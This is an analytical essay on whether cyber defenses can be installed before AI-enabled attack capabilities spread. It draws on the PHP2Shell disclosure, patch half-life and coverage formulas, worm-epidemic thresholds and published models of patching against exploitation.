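# Can Defenses Be Deployed Before AI Attack Capabilities Spread? Timing Models and Evidence

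## What is the race, and what does each side have to reach?

New attack methods and the defenses against them both take time to spread. If artificial intelligence (AI) makes some kind of attack much easier, the damage depends heavily on how many targets are already protected when would-be attackers gain the ability. Most of the evidence comes from computer security, where researchers can date both when a fix arrived and when attacks began.

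On October 21, 2026, the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws. The flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in. A few hours later, almost no servers showed a fixed version (Cran, 2026, *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619*). Nine days after the release, much of the internet was still vulnerable, according to the security journalist Zack Whittaker (2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*).

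The wave of break-ins that many people expected did not come. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said on October 22 that none had yet worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Whittaker attributes this partly to careful secrecy before the release and partly to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. If they had been easier to exploit, the same slow patching might have led to the break-ins people expected.

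The general question is what share of potential target systems already has the matching defense when attackers gain a capability. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model and its successors, argues that the central national security risk is that defenders may be unable to keep pace with attackers, who have stronger incentives and fewer barriers to automating their work.

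### What defenders do and what attackers do

A flaw, or vulnerability, is an error in software that weakens its security. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a flaw to do something the software's designers did not allow. A flaw can exist for years without an exploit. Whittaker recounts that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so they went unfixed. In 2026 a team called Calif, with some help from AI, built working exploits.

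Defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix, test it, release it and get it installed. Calif reported its findings privately to the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the language. This is called coordinated disclosure, and the agreed period of secrecy before publication is called an embargo. For some months the foundation and its partners used the embargo to get fixes to the largest web hosting companies, while everyone else had to wait until October 21 to start installing them.

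At installation, the work passes from a few experts to a very large number of owners, and it is easy to get wrong. Cran warns that updating WordPress, a popular program for running websites, does not update the PHP underneath it, and that owners who install the new version of PHP must still restart every process running the old one. Many firewalls and phone systems come with their own copy of PHP, so their owners depend on the manufacturer for a fix. On the afternoon of the release, Palo Alto Networks did not yet have one for its firewall software.

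Attackers need an offensive capability, which here means the ability to carry out a given kind of attack with an AI system's help. Diffusion is the spread of such a capability from its first holders to many other actors. An attacker who has the capability must still turn it into an attack that works on real targets. For example, many supposed PHP2Shell exploits were circulating on release day, but Cran notes that the early ones reportedly failed and that many followed a mistaken theory about where the problem lay.

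A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, and an N-day is a public flaw that has not yet been fixed everywhere. PHP2Shell was strictly neither during its embargo, because the maintainers knew about it and the public did not. Many writers would still call it a zero-day, since no public patch existed. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts came on October 17, four days before the patches, and that mass activity began shortly after the patches were released. Whittaker infers that some skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. The mass activity falls in the patch gap, the time between when outsiders can see a fix and when users receive it.

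To compare the two sides, one needs a few quantities:

- **Lead time (L)** runs from when defenders can start work until the attackers of concern can use the capability. It differs between defenders. The big hosting companies had months; an ordinary site owner could start only after the first attempts had been made.
- **Preparation delay (d)** is the time defenders need to produce a defense that is ready to deploy.
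- **Coverage** is the share of exposed systems on which a defense is working. A server with the patch on its disk and the old code still running does not count.
- **Half-life (h)** is the time in which the number of systems still awaiting a fix falls by half. With a half-life of 30 days, 10,000 waiting machines become 5,000 after a month and 2,500 after two.
- **Uncovered floor (f)** is the share of systems that never receive the defense. If it is 10%, coverage stops at 90% however long one waits.
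- **Hazard rate** is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If each unpatched machine has a steady 1% chance per day of getting its patch, the half-life is about 69 days. The same idea applies to the arrival of a first working exploit.
- **Exposure** is the share of systems that are unprotected while a usable attack exists. Summed over time it gives cumulative exposure: 40% of systems unprotected for ten days adds up to the equivalent of four days with every system unprotected.

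By this definition, an unpatched machine adds nothing to exposure until somebody has a usable attack. PHP servers had the flaws for more than a decade, but there may have been no exposure for most of that time. If AI makes it faster to turn a known bug into a working exploit, old bugs that maintainers had reasonably ignored can become urgent at the same time.

### Feasible, available, deployed

People who say that "we have a defense" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the next.

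A defense is feasible if someone could build it with known methods, and available once the owner of a given system can get a finished version. A repair for the PHP bugs that researchers had found in 2024 was presumably feasible from then on. It became available for supported versions of PHP on October 21. PHP's maintainers issue no fixed release for version 8.1 or earlier, as Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* states. They did publish the source code of a fix for three of those older versions, but it is of little use to owners who cannot compile PHP.

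A defense is deployed when it is working on the systems that need it, and coverage is the share of those systems where it is working. Cran found that 73.5% of the internet-facing PHP services that disclose their version ran 8.1 or older, so their owners could not simply install the official release. The share left unprotected could be lower, because some owners will move to a newer version and some software distributors add the repair to old versions themselves, possibly without changing the version number that a scan detects. The count also leaves out every server that hides its version.

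Claims about AI require the same care. A demonstration that a model can repair flaws automatically is evidence that automatic repair is feasible. Whether a hospital's ten-year-old server gets the repair depends mostly on factors other than the model.

### Why not keep the capability away from attackers?

Slow patching would matter much less if attackers never gained the capability. Governments and AI companies can try to keep it from them by controlling who may build or use the most capable models. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call such measures capability-modifying interventions and argue that they become less effective as a capability spreads.

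Their main reason is that the cost of training a model falls over time. By one estimate, the computing needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By the time of the paper, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. A rule that applies to everyone who can reach a fixed level of capability therefore covers more and more people, perhaps eventually private individuals, and the paper describes this as impractical and undesirable.

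Safeguards inside the models also fail to stop all misuse. Some developers release models without them. Others publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and a small team can often remove the safeguards cheaply. Thieves can copy private models. Restrictions also block good uses. For example, a model that refuses to discuss viruses is less useful to a medical student.

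We can't tell from the price of GPT-3 how fast any particular hacking ability spreads; that has to be measured. But according to Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) think powerful offensive AI can no longer be confined to benign actors.

Bernardi and colleagues conclude that society must also adapt, by which they mean reducing the harm from a capability while taking its spread as given. Society can make harmful use harder or costlier (avoidance), stop it from succeeding (defense), or limit the damage after it succeeds (remedy). Against attacks on a power grid, this might mean better detection of intruders, faster patching, and practiced plans for restarting the grid. Patching is only one part of adaptation, so a society that patches slowly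 has other options.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A frontier policy applies to the few developers building the most advanced systems, which require enormous computing clusters. A policy aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack the power grid, has to cover more people over time as that capability becomes cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

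Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know roughly what is coming and can prepare. Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the spread, for instance by keeping new frontier models private for a while. The other is to forecast the capability better so that work begins sooner. Delay makes the lead time end later, and forecasting makes it start earlier. The lead time can differ from the buffer, for example when the attacker of concern is a well-funded state, which may have the capability long before it is widely available.

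Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed a lasting regime to keep dangerous models from malicious actors. The two sides are closer than they look, since Toner supports limited restrictions that buy time and reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two. They mainly disagree about whether anyone can hold back a fixed level of capability indefinitely without unacceptable downsides.

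Another reply is that defenders will always have better models than attackers and can use them to beat attacks. Toner grants that this may work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one use of the buffer. But a better model protects a computer only after the defenses built with it are deployed there.

### A buffer protects nobody unless someone uses it

Recent experience supports this obvious objection to relying on buffers. Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions* reviews the months since Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026. It finds that new models discovered more flaws, and faster, but that repair did not speed up to match. According to an analysis in Lawfare, AI has also so far helped more with finding flaws than with developing patches. The analysis still favors managed access, an early, restricted release of powerful models to defenders, to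 buy time, but notes that this delays the models' benefits for everyone else.

Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why known remedies go unused: too few people understand them, institutions lack money or skill, and countries fail to coordinate. The PHP Foundation is a good example of the second. Whittaker reports that it receives more and more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same. A longer embargo would have given the foundation more time, but it would not have added contributors.

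The historical comparisons suggest that societies can adapt, but slowly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* mentions smoking, where effective measures took decades to follow the evidence of harm. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion essay, points to road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, airbags and speed limits worked, but cars had been common for decades by then, whereas an adaptation buffer may last months or a few years. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard, to prevent huge damage.

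### How much coverage is enough?

The answer depends on how harm grows with the number of unprotected systems.

An intruder may need only one vulnerable machine to get into a company's network. Suppose the company has 300 machines, any of which would do, and each independently has a 99% chance of being patched. The chance that at least one is unpatched is about 95%. If each machine instead has a 99.9% chance of being patched, that chance is still about 26%. Toner accepts the premise that "even a single attack could be catastrophic" when the target is critical infrastructure, and in such cases good average coverage is not enough. It makes more sense to ensure that one breach does not lead to disaster, for instance by giving hospitals backup power, a remedy that Bernardi and colleagues list.

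In other cases harm grows roughly in proportion to the unprotected share. If criminals deface or rob small websites of similar value one at a time, raising coverage from 90% to 95% halves the number of possible victims. Every patch does some good, even if it comes late, and there is no threshold to reach. Much of the feared damage from PHP2Shell was probably of this kind, though a scan can't measure losses by counting vulnerable sites, because it counts a bank and a hobbyist's blog equally.

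An attack that spreads from machine to machine behaves more like an infectious disease. Suppose each infected machine would infect five others if none were protected. With 80% of machines patched, four of those five attempts fail on average, and each infection produces one more. Above 80%, the outbreak shrinks, so even unpatched machines gain some protection. If each machine would infect twenty others, the threshold rises to 95%. These figures assume that patched machines are distributed at random. In practice, unpatched machines are often clustered, for example in one neglected network, and an attack can spread through the cluster even when overall coverage is well above the threshold.

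## When does a feasible defense still arrive too late?

A coverage target, such as the 80% that stops some outbreaks, helps only if owners reach it before attackers arrive. Whether they do depends on how much warning they get, how long the defense takes to build and how quickly they install it. A short formula can illustrate how these factors combine, but it is not a forecast for any real software.

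### Coverage over time

Suppose defenders start work on day 0. For the first d days, the preparation delay, they have nothing to hand out, so every system is unprotected. From then on owners install the defense, and the number of systems still waiting for it halves every h days. A share f of systems never receives it. From day d onward, the unprotected share on day t is

S(t) = f + (1 − f) · 2^(−(t − d)/h)

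The second term counts everyone outside the floor f, cut in half once for every half-life that has passed since day d.

Now let the attackers arrive on day L, and suppose that defenders can tolerate an unprotected share of at most e on that day. They need S(L) ≤ e. Subtracting f from both sides gives (1 − f) · 2^(−(L − d)/h) ≤ e − f, and solving for L gives

L ≥ d + h · log2((1 − f)/(e − f))

The logarithm is the number of halvings needed to get from 1 − f to e − f, so the lead time has to cover the preparation delay plus that many half-lives.

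The formula breaks down if e is not above f, because the target is then unreachable. In a hospital network where 5% of the devices can never be updated, getting the unprotected share down to 10% takes 4.2 half-lives, and getting it to 6% takes 6.6. No amount of warning is enough to reach 5%, because each half-life protects only half of the updatable devices that are still unprotected. The hospital would have to replace or disconnect some of the old devices, which is a different defense.

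If a fix is ready on day 0, every owner eventually installs it (d = 0 and f = 0), and the unprotected share of systems halves every 100 days, reaching 99% coverage takes 6.64 half-lives, or about 664 days. A 100-day half-life is roughly the baseline for software patches in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022). The best open-weight models trail the leading ones by some months. If that lead is 120 days, 44% of systems are unprotected when attackers arrive, and if it is 210 days, 23% are.

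If the half-life is 30 days, the same leads leave about 6% and under 1% unprotected. The fix is equally good in both cases and exists from the first day. A preparation delay increases the unprotected share. If the fix takes 60 days to write, the 120-day lead with the 100-day half-life leaves 66% unprotected.

### When nobody knows the arrival date

Defenders rarely know L in advance. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a study of when to release powerful AI models, instead treats attacker and defender timing as random. Attackers obtain a comparable model at a constant hazard rate λ, and defenders complete their deployment at a constant rate μ. Defenders finish first with probability μ/(μ + λ), or less if a scheduled public release cuts their head start short.

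In one of Commey's examples, defenders get a one-year head start but need two years on average to deploy, while attackers find a substitute in three months on average. The defenders succeed about 11% of the time. Even an unlimited head start would barely help, because their chance of success can't exceed one in nine.

The same expression applies to a single machine waiting for its patch, with μ set to ln 2/h. If the lead averages 210 days but is random in this way, the expected unprotected share when attackers arrive is 41% for the 100-day half-life, compared with 23% if they are certain to arrive on day 210. For the 30-day half-life, it rises from under 1% to 17%. Randomness raises both shares because coverage grows fastest at the start, so an attack 100 days early catches many more machines than an attack 100 days late would spare.

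A constant hazard is a rather pessimistic assumption, because it means the chance of an attack is the same each day, starting tomorrow, until one occurs. If forecasters can rule out an early attack, the result moves back toward the fixed-date figures.

### From one date to a growing number of attackers

Attackers don't all arrive on one day either. Let A(t) be the share of the eventual attackers who have the capability by day t. A common way to describe such growth is the logistic curve, in which the daily increase is proportional to A · (1 − A). While few people have the capability, growth depends mainly on how many can pass it on, and the number doubles at regular intervals. When most have it, few are left to reach and growth slows. Plotted against time, this makes an S shape:

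A(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here m is the day on which half of them have the capability, and r sets how steep the curve is.

The security expert Bruce Schneier described the same growth in computer security. A few people know about a flaw, an announcement informs more, and then somebody publishes an automatic attack tool and the number who can use the flaw "grows exponentially" (Schneier (2000), in *Crypto-Gram*). For AI the curve may be less smooth. Thousands of people can download a capable open-weight model the day it is released, which makes A(t) jump.

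Cumulative exposure is the integral of A(t) · S(t) over time, so a day counts for more when more attackers are active and more systems are open to them. Schneier called the period when a flaw is open the "window of exposure" and said the goal was to shrink the area under the curve.

The integral is easy if all the attackers arrive on day L and f = 0. Then A is 0 before L and 1 afterward, and what remains is the area under 2^(−(t − d)/h) from L onward. For L at or after d, that is

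2^(−(L − d)/h) · h/ln 2

Exposure is the share of machines unprotected when the attack capability arrives, multiplied by their average remaining wait for protection, which is about 1.44 half-lives. It is measured in days of complete exposure, on which every system would be open to every attacker.

| Half-life | Lead | Unprotected on arrival | Cumulative exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 120 days | 44% | 63 days |
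| 100 days | 210 days | 23% | 34 days |
| 30 days | 120 days | 6% | 2.7 days |
| 30 days | 210 days | 0.8% | 0.3 days |

A shorter half-life reduces both the share of machines that are unprotected when the attack arrives and the time the rest take to be protected. With a lead of 120 days, shortening the half-life from 100 days to 30 cuts the unprotected share on arrival by a factor of seven and cumulative exposure by a factor of 23. If some machines are never protected, cumulative exposure keeps growing for as long as the attack works. If 5% are never protected, they add the equivalent of about 18 days with every machine exposed each year.

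If attackers gain the capability gradually instead of all at once, cumulative exposure rises from 34 days to about 39. This assumes that half the attackers have the capability by day 210, that the number who have it doubles every 30 days early on, and that the half-life stays at 100 days. By day 120, 11% of the attackers are already active and 44% of systems are open to them.

While attackers are still few, A · S keeps rising if their number doubles faster than the number of unprotected systems halves. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, derive a stricter condition from a more detailed model, in which each flaw attracts a growing population of attackers until someone patches it. The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if that population grows more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than they work through the queue of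 patches. An infinite average comes from rare flaws that stay open for a very long time, not from endless exploitation of every flaw. It also depends on attackers multiplying without limit, which a logistic curve rules out. Cosandal and colleagues also analyze a version in which attackers gradually lose interest.

### How late is too late?

When harm is proportional to the number of open systems, cumulative exposure is a fair measure of the damage, and each extra half-life of lead halves the total.

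The company with 300 machines, any of which would let an intruder in, is in a much worse position, and the patch will nearly always come too late for it. To have at least a 95% chance that all its machines are patched on the day attackers arrive, it has to reduce the unprotected share to about 0.017%, which takes 12.5 half-lives. That is about 1,250 days if the half-life is 100 days, and 375 days if it is 30. Every doubling in the number of machines adds another half-life, and a single machine that can never be patched makes the goal impossible.

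For attacks that spread by themselves, the coverage threshold follows from a line of algebra. Let R, the reproduction number, be the average number of machines that one infected machine goes on to infect when none has protection. If a share c of machines has a working defense and the attack picks its targets at random, only R · (1 − c) of those infections succeed. The outbreak shrinks when this is below 1, which means when

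c > 1 − 1/R

This formula gives the 80% for R = 5. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* (Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) presents the same formula for vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic, assuming that people are vaccinated at random and immunity lasts long enough.

To meet the threshold, defenders need enough lead time for the unprotected share to fall to 1/R, which takes log2 R half-lives if there is no floor. For R = 5, that is 232 days with a half-life of 100 days and 70 days with a half-life of 30. At the slower patching rate, a lead of 210 days is about three weeks too short.

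A defense that falls slightly short does much better than one that falls far short. In the simplest models, as Vegvari and colleagues explain, the share P of a susceptible population that an unchecked outbreak eventually infects solves P = 1 − e^(−RP). For a partly protected population, R · S replaces R, where S is the unprotected share. If 23% of machines are unprotected, the outbreak eventually infects about 27% of those, or 6% of all machines. The 120-day lead leaves 44% unprotected, and the outbreak then infects 84% of those, or 37% of all machines.

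If the defense sometimes fails, more machines need it. *Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission* divides the threshold by the vaccine's efficacy. By the same calculation, a defense that works on 95% of the machines that have it must be on 84% of all machines when R is 5. When R is 20, the threshold is 95%, so the same defense would have to be on every machine.

R also applies only if infected machines eventually stop infecting others, for instance because their owners clean them. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, by Shakkottai and Srikant, starts from a model in which machines infected by a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, never stop infecting others. Without any patching, the number of infected machines follows a logistic curve until every vulnerable machine is infected, and protecting only some machines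 would slow the worm but not stop it.

A worm can also spread much faster than owners patch their machines. The Code Red worm had about 360,000 machines to infect, and Shakkottai and Srikant calculate that a worm of its kind would reach a large part of them in about seven hours. If owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days, they patch less than 1% of them in that time, so the outcome depends almost entirely on how many machines were already protected when the worm began to spread.

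A defense has to spread about as fast as the worm to matter during the outbreak. In Shakkottai and Srikant's Code Red example, a fixed set of servers handing out patches still leaves 200,000 machines infected after seven hours. If patched machines pass the patch on to others, and the patch can spread twice as fast as the worm, infections peak at around 1,000 and the outbreak ends in about five hours. *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches* (Vojnovic and Ganesh, 2005) finds that the final number of infected machines grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of the infection rate to the patching rate, so modest delays in automatic patching can lead to many more infections.

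The 1 − 1/R rule is least reliable when some machines have far more connections than others. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, the physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied networks in which most members have few links and a handful have an enormous number. They found that an infection can persist in such a network however weakly it spreads. Strictly, this holds only for networks of unlimited size, but they used it to explain data from real computer viruses. Their later paper, *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, concludes that immunization succeeds in these networks only if it takes advantage of the uneven connections.

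Defenders can benefit by protecting the best-connected machines first. Planning also helps in less extreme populations. Vegvari and colleagues cite a model of a mild form of smallpox in Brazil in which the best plan required vaccinating a third fewer people than choosing households at random.

### Do defenses really spread by steady halving?

The defenders' curve and the attackers' S-curve are both special cases of a model from marketing. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables (1969)*, Frank Bass assumed that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought the product. The hazard rate for someone who has not yet bought is p + qF, where F is the share who have, p is the rate at which people decide on their own, and q is the strength of imitation. If q is zero, the hazard is constant and the number still waiting halves at regular intervals.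 If p is zero, the result is the logistic curve.

Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables, and it predicted the size and timing of peak sales well. For past products, p has typically been about 0.03 a year and q about 0.38, so most buyers were imitators. This agrees with Everett Rogers, who popularized the study of diffusion with his 1962 book and described diffusion as communication among the members of a social system.

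On that evidence, steady halving looks like the wrong curve for new products. It is more plausible for routine patches, because automatic updates install on each machine regardless of what happens on others, and Lohn and Jackson note that several researchers have found an exponential pattern in patch deployment. A new kind of defense, such as an AI tool that searches a company's own code for flaws, is more like a consumer product, because owners have to hear about it and come to trust it.

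A Bass curve with the typical ratio of q to p, rescaled so that half of all systems are covered on day 100, gives 17% coverage on day 50, against 29% if the uncovered share halves steadily. By day 200 the Bass curve is ahead, at 94% against 75%, and it reaches 99% on about day 270 instead of day 664. The simple formula therefore overestimates the coverage of a defense that spreads by imitation when the lead is short, and underestimates it when the lead is long.

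Differences between owners bend the curve the other way. Suppose the unprotected share halves every 10 days among half of all machines and every 300 days among the other half. Overall coverage reaches 50% after about 36 days. A constant half-life of 36 days would leave 1% of machines unprotected after 240 days, but the true figure would be 29%, almost all of them in the slower group. Measuring only the first few weeks of a rollout can therefore lead to a large underestimate of how many machines will stay unprotected.

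The half-life can also lengthen when defenders are overloaded. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation (2026)* models a team sorting incoming flaws by urgency. When flaws arrive faster than the team can sort them, dangerous ones wait behind trivial ones and exposure rises. If AI finds flaws in large numbers, each fix's half-life could lengthen just as attackers are getting faster.

### What else the formula leaves out

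Attackers choose their targets. Suppose a criminal group can handle 1,000 break-ins a month and a million servers run the vulnerable program. At 99% coverage, 10,000 servers are still open, enough to keep the group busy for ten months, so raising coverage from 56% to 99% might not reduce the number of victims in the first month. In early 2000, thieves stole credit card numbers through a flaw in Microsoft's web server, and Schneier points out that a patch had been available for a year and a half. With a half-life of 100 days, only about 2% of servers would still have been open by then, but the thieves just had to find them. Conversely, if banks patch before hobbyists do, the expected loss falls faster than the unprotected share.

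Defenses can also stop working, as when an owner restores an old backup without the patch or attackers find a way around a filter. If 0.1% of protected systems lose their protection each day and the half-life of unprotected systems is 100 days, the unprotected share levels off at about 13%, even if every owner is willing to install the fix. More lead time doesn't lower that level, so someone has to keep checking the systems that were already protected.

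Some fixes also depend on other fixes, as with the firewalls that contain their own copy of PHP. If a system needs two such steps in sequence, each with a half-life of 100 days, a lead of 210 days leaves 57% of systems unprotected, compared with 23% if one step is enough.

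## What do models of patching against exploitation predict?

Lohn and Jackson used historical data to estimate when attackers arrive, whereas the formulas so far require a guess. They fitted separate curves to the time developers take to write a patch, the time owners take to install it, and the time attackers take to write an exploit. Combining the three gives the share of systems open to attack on each day after a flaw becomes public.

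The model covers only flaws that became public before a patch existed. In the data behind it, 22% of patches came after disclosure, and developers had the other 78% ready beforehand.

### The three curves

The share of these flaws that have a patch by day t is

1 − e^(−(t/18.2)^0.57)

This is a Weibull distribution, which lets an unpatched flaw's daily chance of getting a patch change over time. An exponent of 1 would keep that chance constant. With an exponent of 0.57, it falls as the flaw ages, so developers tend to fix a flaw quickly or leave it for a long time. By this curve, half the flaws have a patch within ten days, but 7% still have none after 100. The average wait is 29 days.

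Installation follows the steady halving of the previous section. The share of owners who have installed an available patch after t days is

1 − e^(−t/144)

The average wait is 144 days, which gives the half-life of about 100. The average comes from *The Attack of the Clones*, a 2015 study by Nappa, Johnson and colleagues that covered programs such as browsers and document readers, so it may not fit servers or factory equipment. Lohn and Jackson also note that the study did not separate writing a patch from installing it, so their model counts some of the delay twice. The model also assumes that every owner eventually installs the patch.

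For exploits, the share of flaws that have one by day t is

0.135 · t^0.349 · e^(−0.00079t)

The middle factor is a power law, which rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The last factor caps it, because attackers never write exploits for some flaws. The curve gives 13% after one day, about half after 50 days and 79% after a year. It is based on ExploitDB, a public collection of exploits, and the records of a private exploit developer show similar timing. The curve starts to fall after about 442 days, but a running total can't fall, so the curve is only usable for about the first year.

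### Why the two patching delays add

Nobody can install a patch before someone has written it, so each owner waits for both steps, and the average total is 29 + 144 = 173 days. Finding the share of systems patched by a given day takes more work, because a 50-day wait might be 5 days of writing and 45 of installation, or 40 and 10. The calculation has to add up all the possible splits, which mathematicians call a convolution. If developers finish patches at rate w(s) on day s, the patched share by day t is

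∫ w(s) · (1 − e^(−(t − s)/144)) ds, for s from 0 to t

(The equation printed in the paper has a cumulative curve where w(s) should be, but the published results match the correct calculation.) A system gets its patch early only if both waits are short, which is rare. The share of systems still unpatched is 98% after ten days, 78% after 55 days and 11% after a year.

Lohn and Jackson then multiply the unpatched share by the share of flaws that have an exploit. The product peaks at 41% on day 55 (78% times 52%) and falls to 8.5% after a year.

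The 41% is an average over many flaws. On day 55, 78% of systems are open to a flaw that has a working exploit, and none are open to a flaw that lacks one. Multiplying the two shares also assumes that how quickly a flaw is exploited is unrelated to how quickly it is patched. Lohn and Jackson concede that this may be wrong, since a flaw that is quick to exploit may also be quick to fix. Attackers might also prefer programs whose owners patch slowly, which would make the true figure higher.

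### Which speed-up matters most?

The table shows the model's results recalculated from the published curves, with one or two steps changed at a time. The last column is cumulative exposure over the first year, in days of complete exposure.

| Change | Peak exposure | Day 100 | Day 365 | First-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% (day 55) | 37% | 8.5% | 92 days |
| Instant patch writing | 36% (day 45) | 31% | 6% | 76 days |
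| Installation five times faster | 28% (day 18) | 10% | under 1% | 27 days |
| Instant exploits | 100% (day 0) | 60% | 11% | 157 days |
| Instant exploits and instant patch writing | 100% (day 0) | 50% | 8% | 133 days |
| Instant exploits, installation five times faster | 100% (day 0) | 15% | under 1% | 57 days |

Even instant patch writing would reduce exposure only slightly, because writing takes up about a sixth of the average wait. The row for instant patch writing also roughly describes the 78% of flaws whose patch was ready at disclosure, so exposure for a typical flaw is slightly lower than the headline 41%.

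Installing patches five times faster cuts exposure on day 100 to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Lohn and Jackson call this a 400% decrease in their policy brief, which can only mean a factor of four. They say peak exposure falls by about 25%, but the curves show a fall of about 30%.

Instant exploits do the most damage, leaving more than half of all systems exposed until about day 130. If AI also makes patch writing instant, exposure on day 100 is still about a third higher than in the original model. Equal progress in writing exploits and patches therefore favors attackers, because they can use an exploit as soon as it exists, while system owners still take time to install patches.

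The rows with instant exploits are now more realistic, because the fitted curves rest on data from before 2022, when people wrote exploits by hand. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a finding that turning a flaw into an exploit took about three weeks on average, and warns that AI could remove the limit set by human labor. In a 2026 campaign against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, an attacker using hundreds of AI agents achieved the first real break-in in under four hours. Cosandal and colleagues, citing the case, report at least 440 affected installations in 48 countries. One campaign doesn't establish the average for all flaws, but planning around a 50-day median would be too risky.

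Even if exploits are instant, five-fold faster installation lowers the first-year total to 57 days, from 92 in the original model. For roughly the first 50 days, however, more systems are exposed than in the original model, because nobody can install anything on day 0. Faster installation therefore protects well against criminals who keep using old flaws for months, but poorly against an attacker who strikes in the first week.

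### When flaws queue and attackers multiply

Lohn and Jackson's model treats each flaw separately, so a hundred extra flaws would not delay any patch. In practice, the same few people often have to deal with all the flaws, which Cosandal and colleagues model as a queue. New flaws appear at rate γ, and defenders discover each one at rate δ. They then patch the discovered flaws one at a time, at rate μ, in order of discovery.

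If new flaws arrive at least as fast as defenders can patch them (γ ≥ μ), the line grows forever. If they arrive more slowly, the average time from joining the line to being fixed is 1/(μ − γ), which rises steeply as defenders near capacity. For example, if defenders can patch 10 flaws a week, going from 8 new flaws a week to 9 doubles the average time from half a week to a full week.

Meanwhile, every attacker active on an unpatched flaw draws in others at rate λ, and uses the flaw and leaves at rate θ, so their number grows at rate λ − θ. A few more arrive independently. In symbols, the stability condition from the previous section, which keeps the expected number of exploits per flaw finite, is

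λ − θ < δ and λ − θ < μ − γ

The expected number of attackers exploiting a flaw grows exponentially with the flaw's age, while the chance that it is still unpatched shrinks exponentially. Their product falls toward zero only if the chance shrinks faster than the number of attackers grows. How fast the chance shrinks depends on the slower of discovery and patching. For a fixed total of δ and μ, defenders do best when δ equals μ − γ.

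In the paper's numerical example, the number of attackers initially grows at a rate of 0.15 per unit of time, defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25, and the spare patching capacity μ − γ is 0.20. Both conditions hold, and the average flaw is exploited 34 times. AI then doubles the rate at which attackers arrive and recruit others, and the rates at which defenders discover and patch flaws.

| Rate | Before | After doubling |
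|---|---|---|
| Attacker growth (λ − θ) | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery (δ) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare patching capacity (μ − γ) | 0.20 | 1.20 |

The attacker growth rate now exceeds the discovery rate, so the expected number of exploits becomes infinite. The extra patching capacity doesn't help, because defenders can't patch vulnerabilities they haven't found. Defenders would have to speed up by a factor of more than 2.2 to make the expected number finite again.

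The result depends heavily on what the example holds fixed. AI doubles recruitment, but each attacker still takes as long as before to use the flaw and leave, so growth rises almost fourfold. If attackers also finish twice as fast, growth only doubles, to 0.30, and the same formula gives about 7 exploits per flaw, down from the original 34. Assuming that attackers leave sooner may be too favorable to defenders, since a real criminal who succeeds once usually uses the same exploit on the next victim. The example proves only that equal speed-ups can make defenders worse off.

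If new flaws also arrive twice as fast, for instance because AI writes more software, every process runs at double speed. Each flaw is still exploited 34 times, but twice as many flaws appear each month. An earlier queue model in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar result. When AI quadruples the speed of flaw arrivals, attacks and patching, successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time, while the typical backlog does not change. If defenders alone do not speed up, exploits rise to 13.23.

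### Where the models agree, and how to test them

Both models imply that speeding up an already fast step is mostly wasted effort, but they differ on which step is slow. Lohn and Jackson begin their model when a flaw becomes public, so discovery can't be the bottleneck. Cosandal and colleagues include discovery but treat patching as a single event, which leaves out the delay while many owners have yet to install the fix. Their queue fits a company that maintains its own software. A popular program with millions of separate owners is closer to Lohn and Jackson's model, although each owner may have a queue too.

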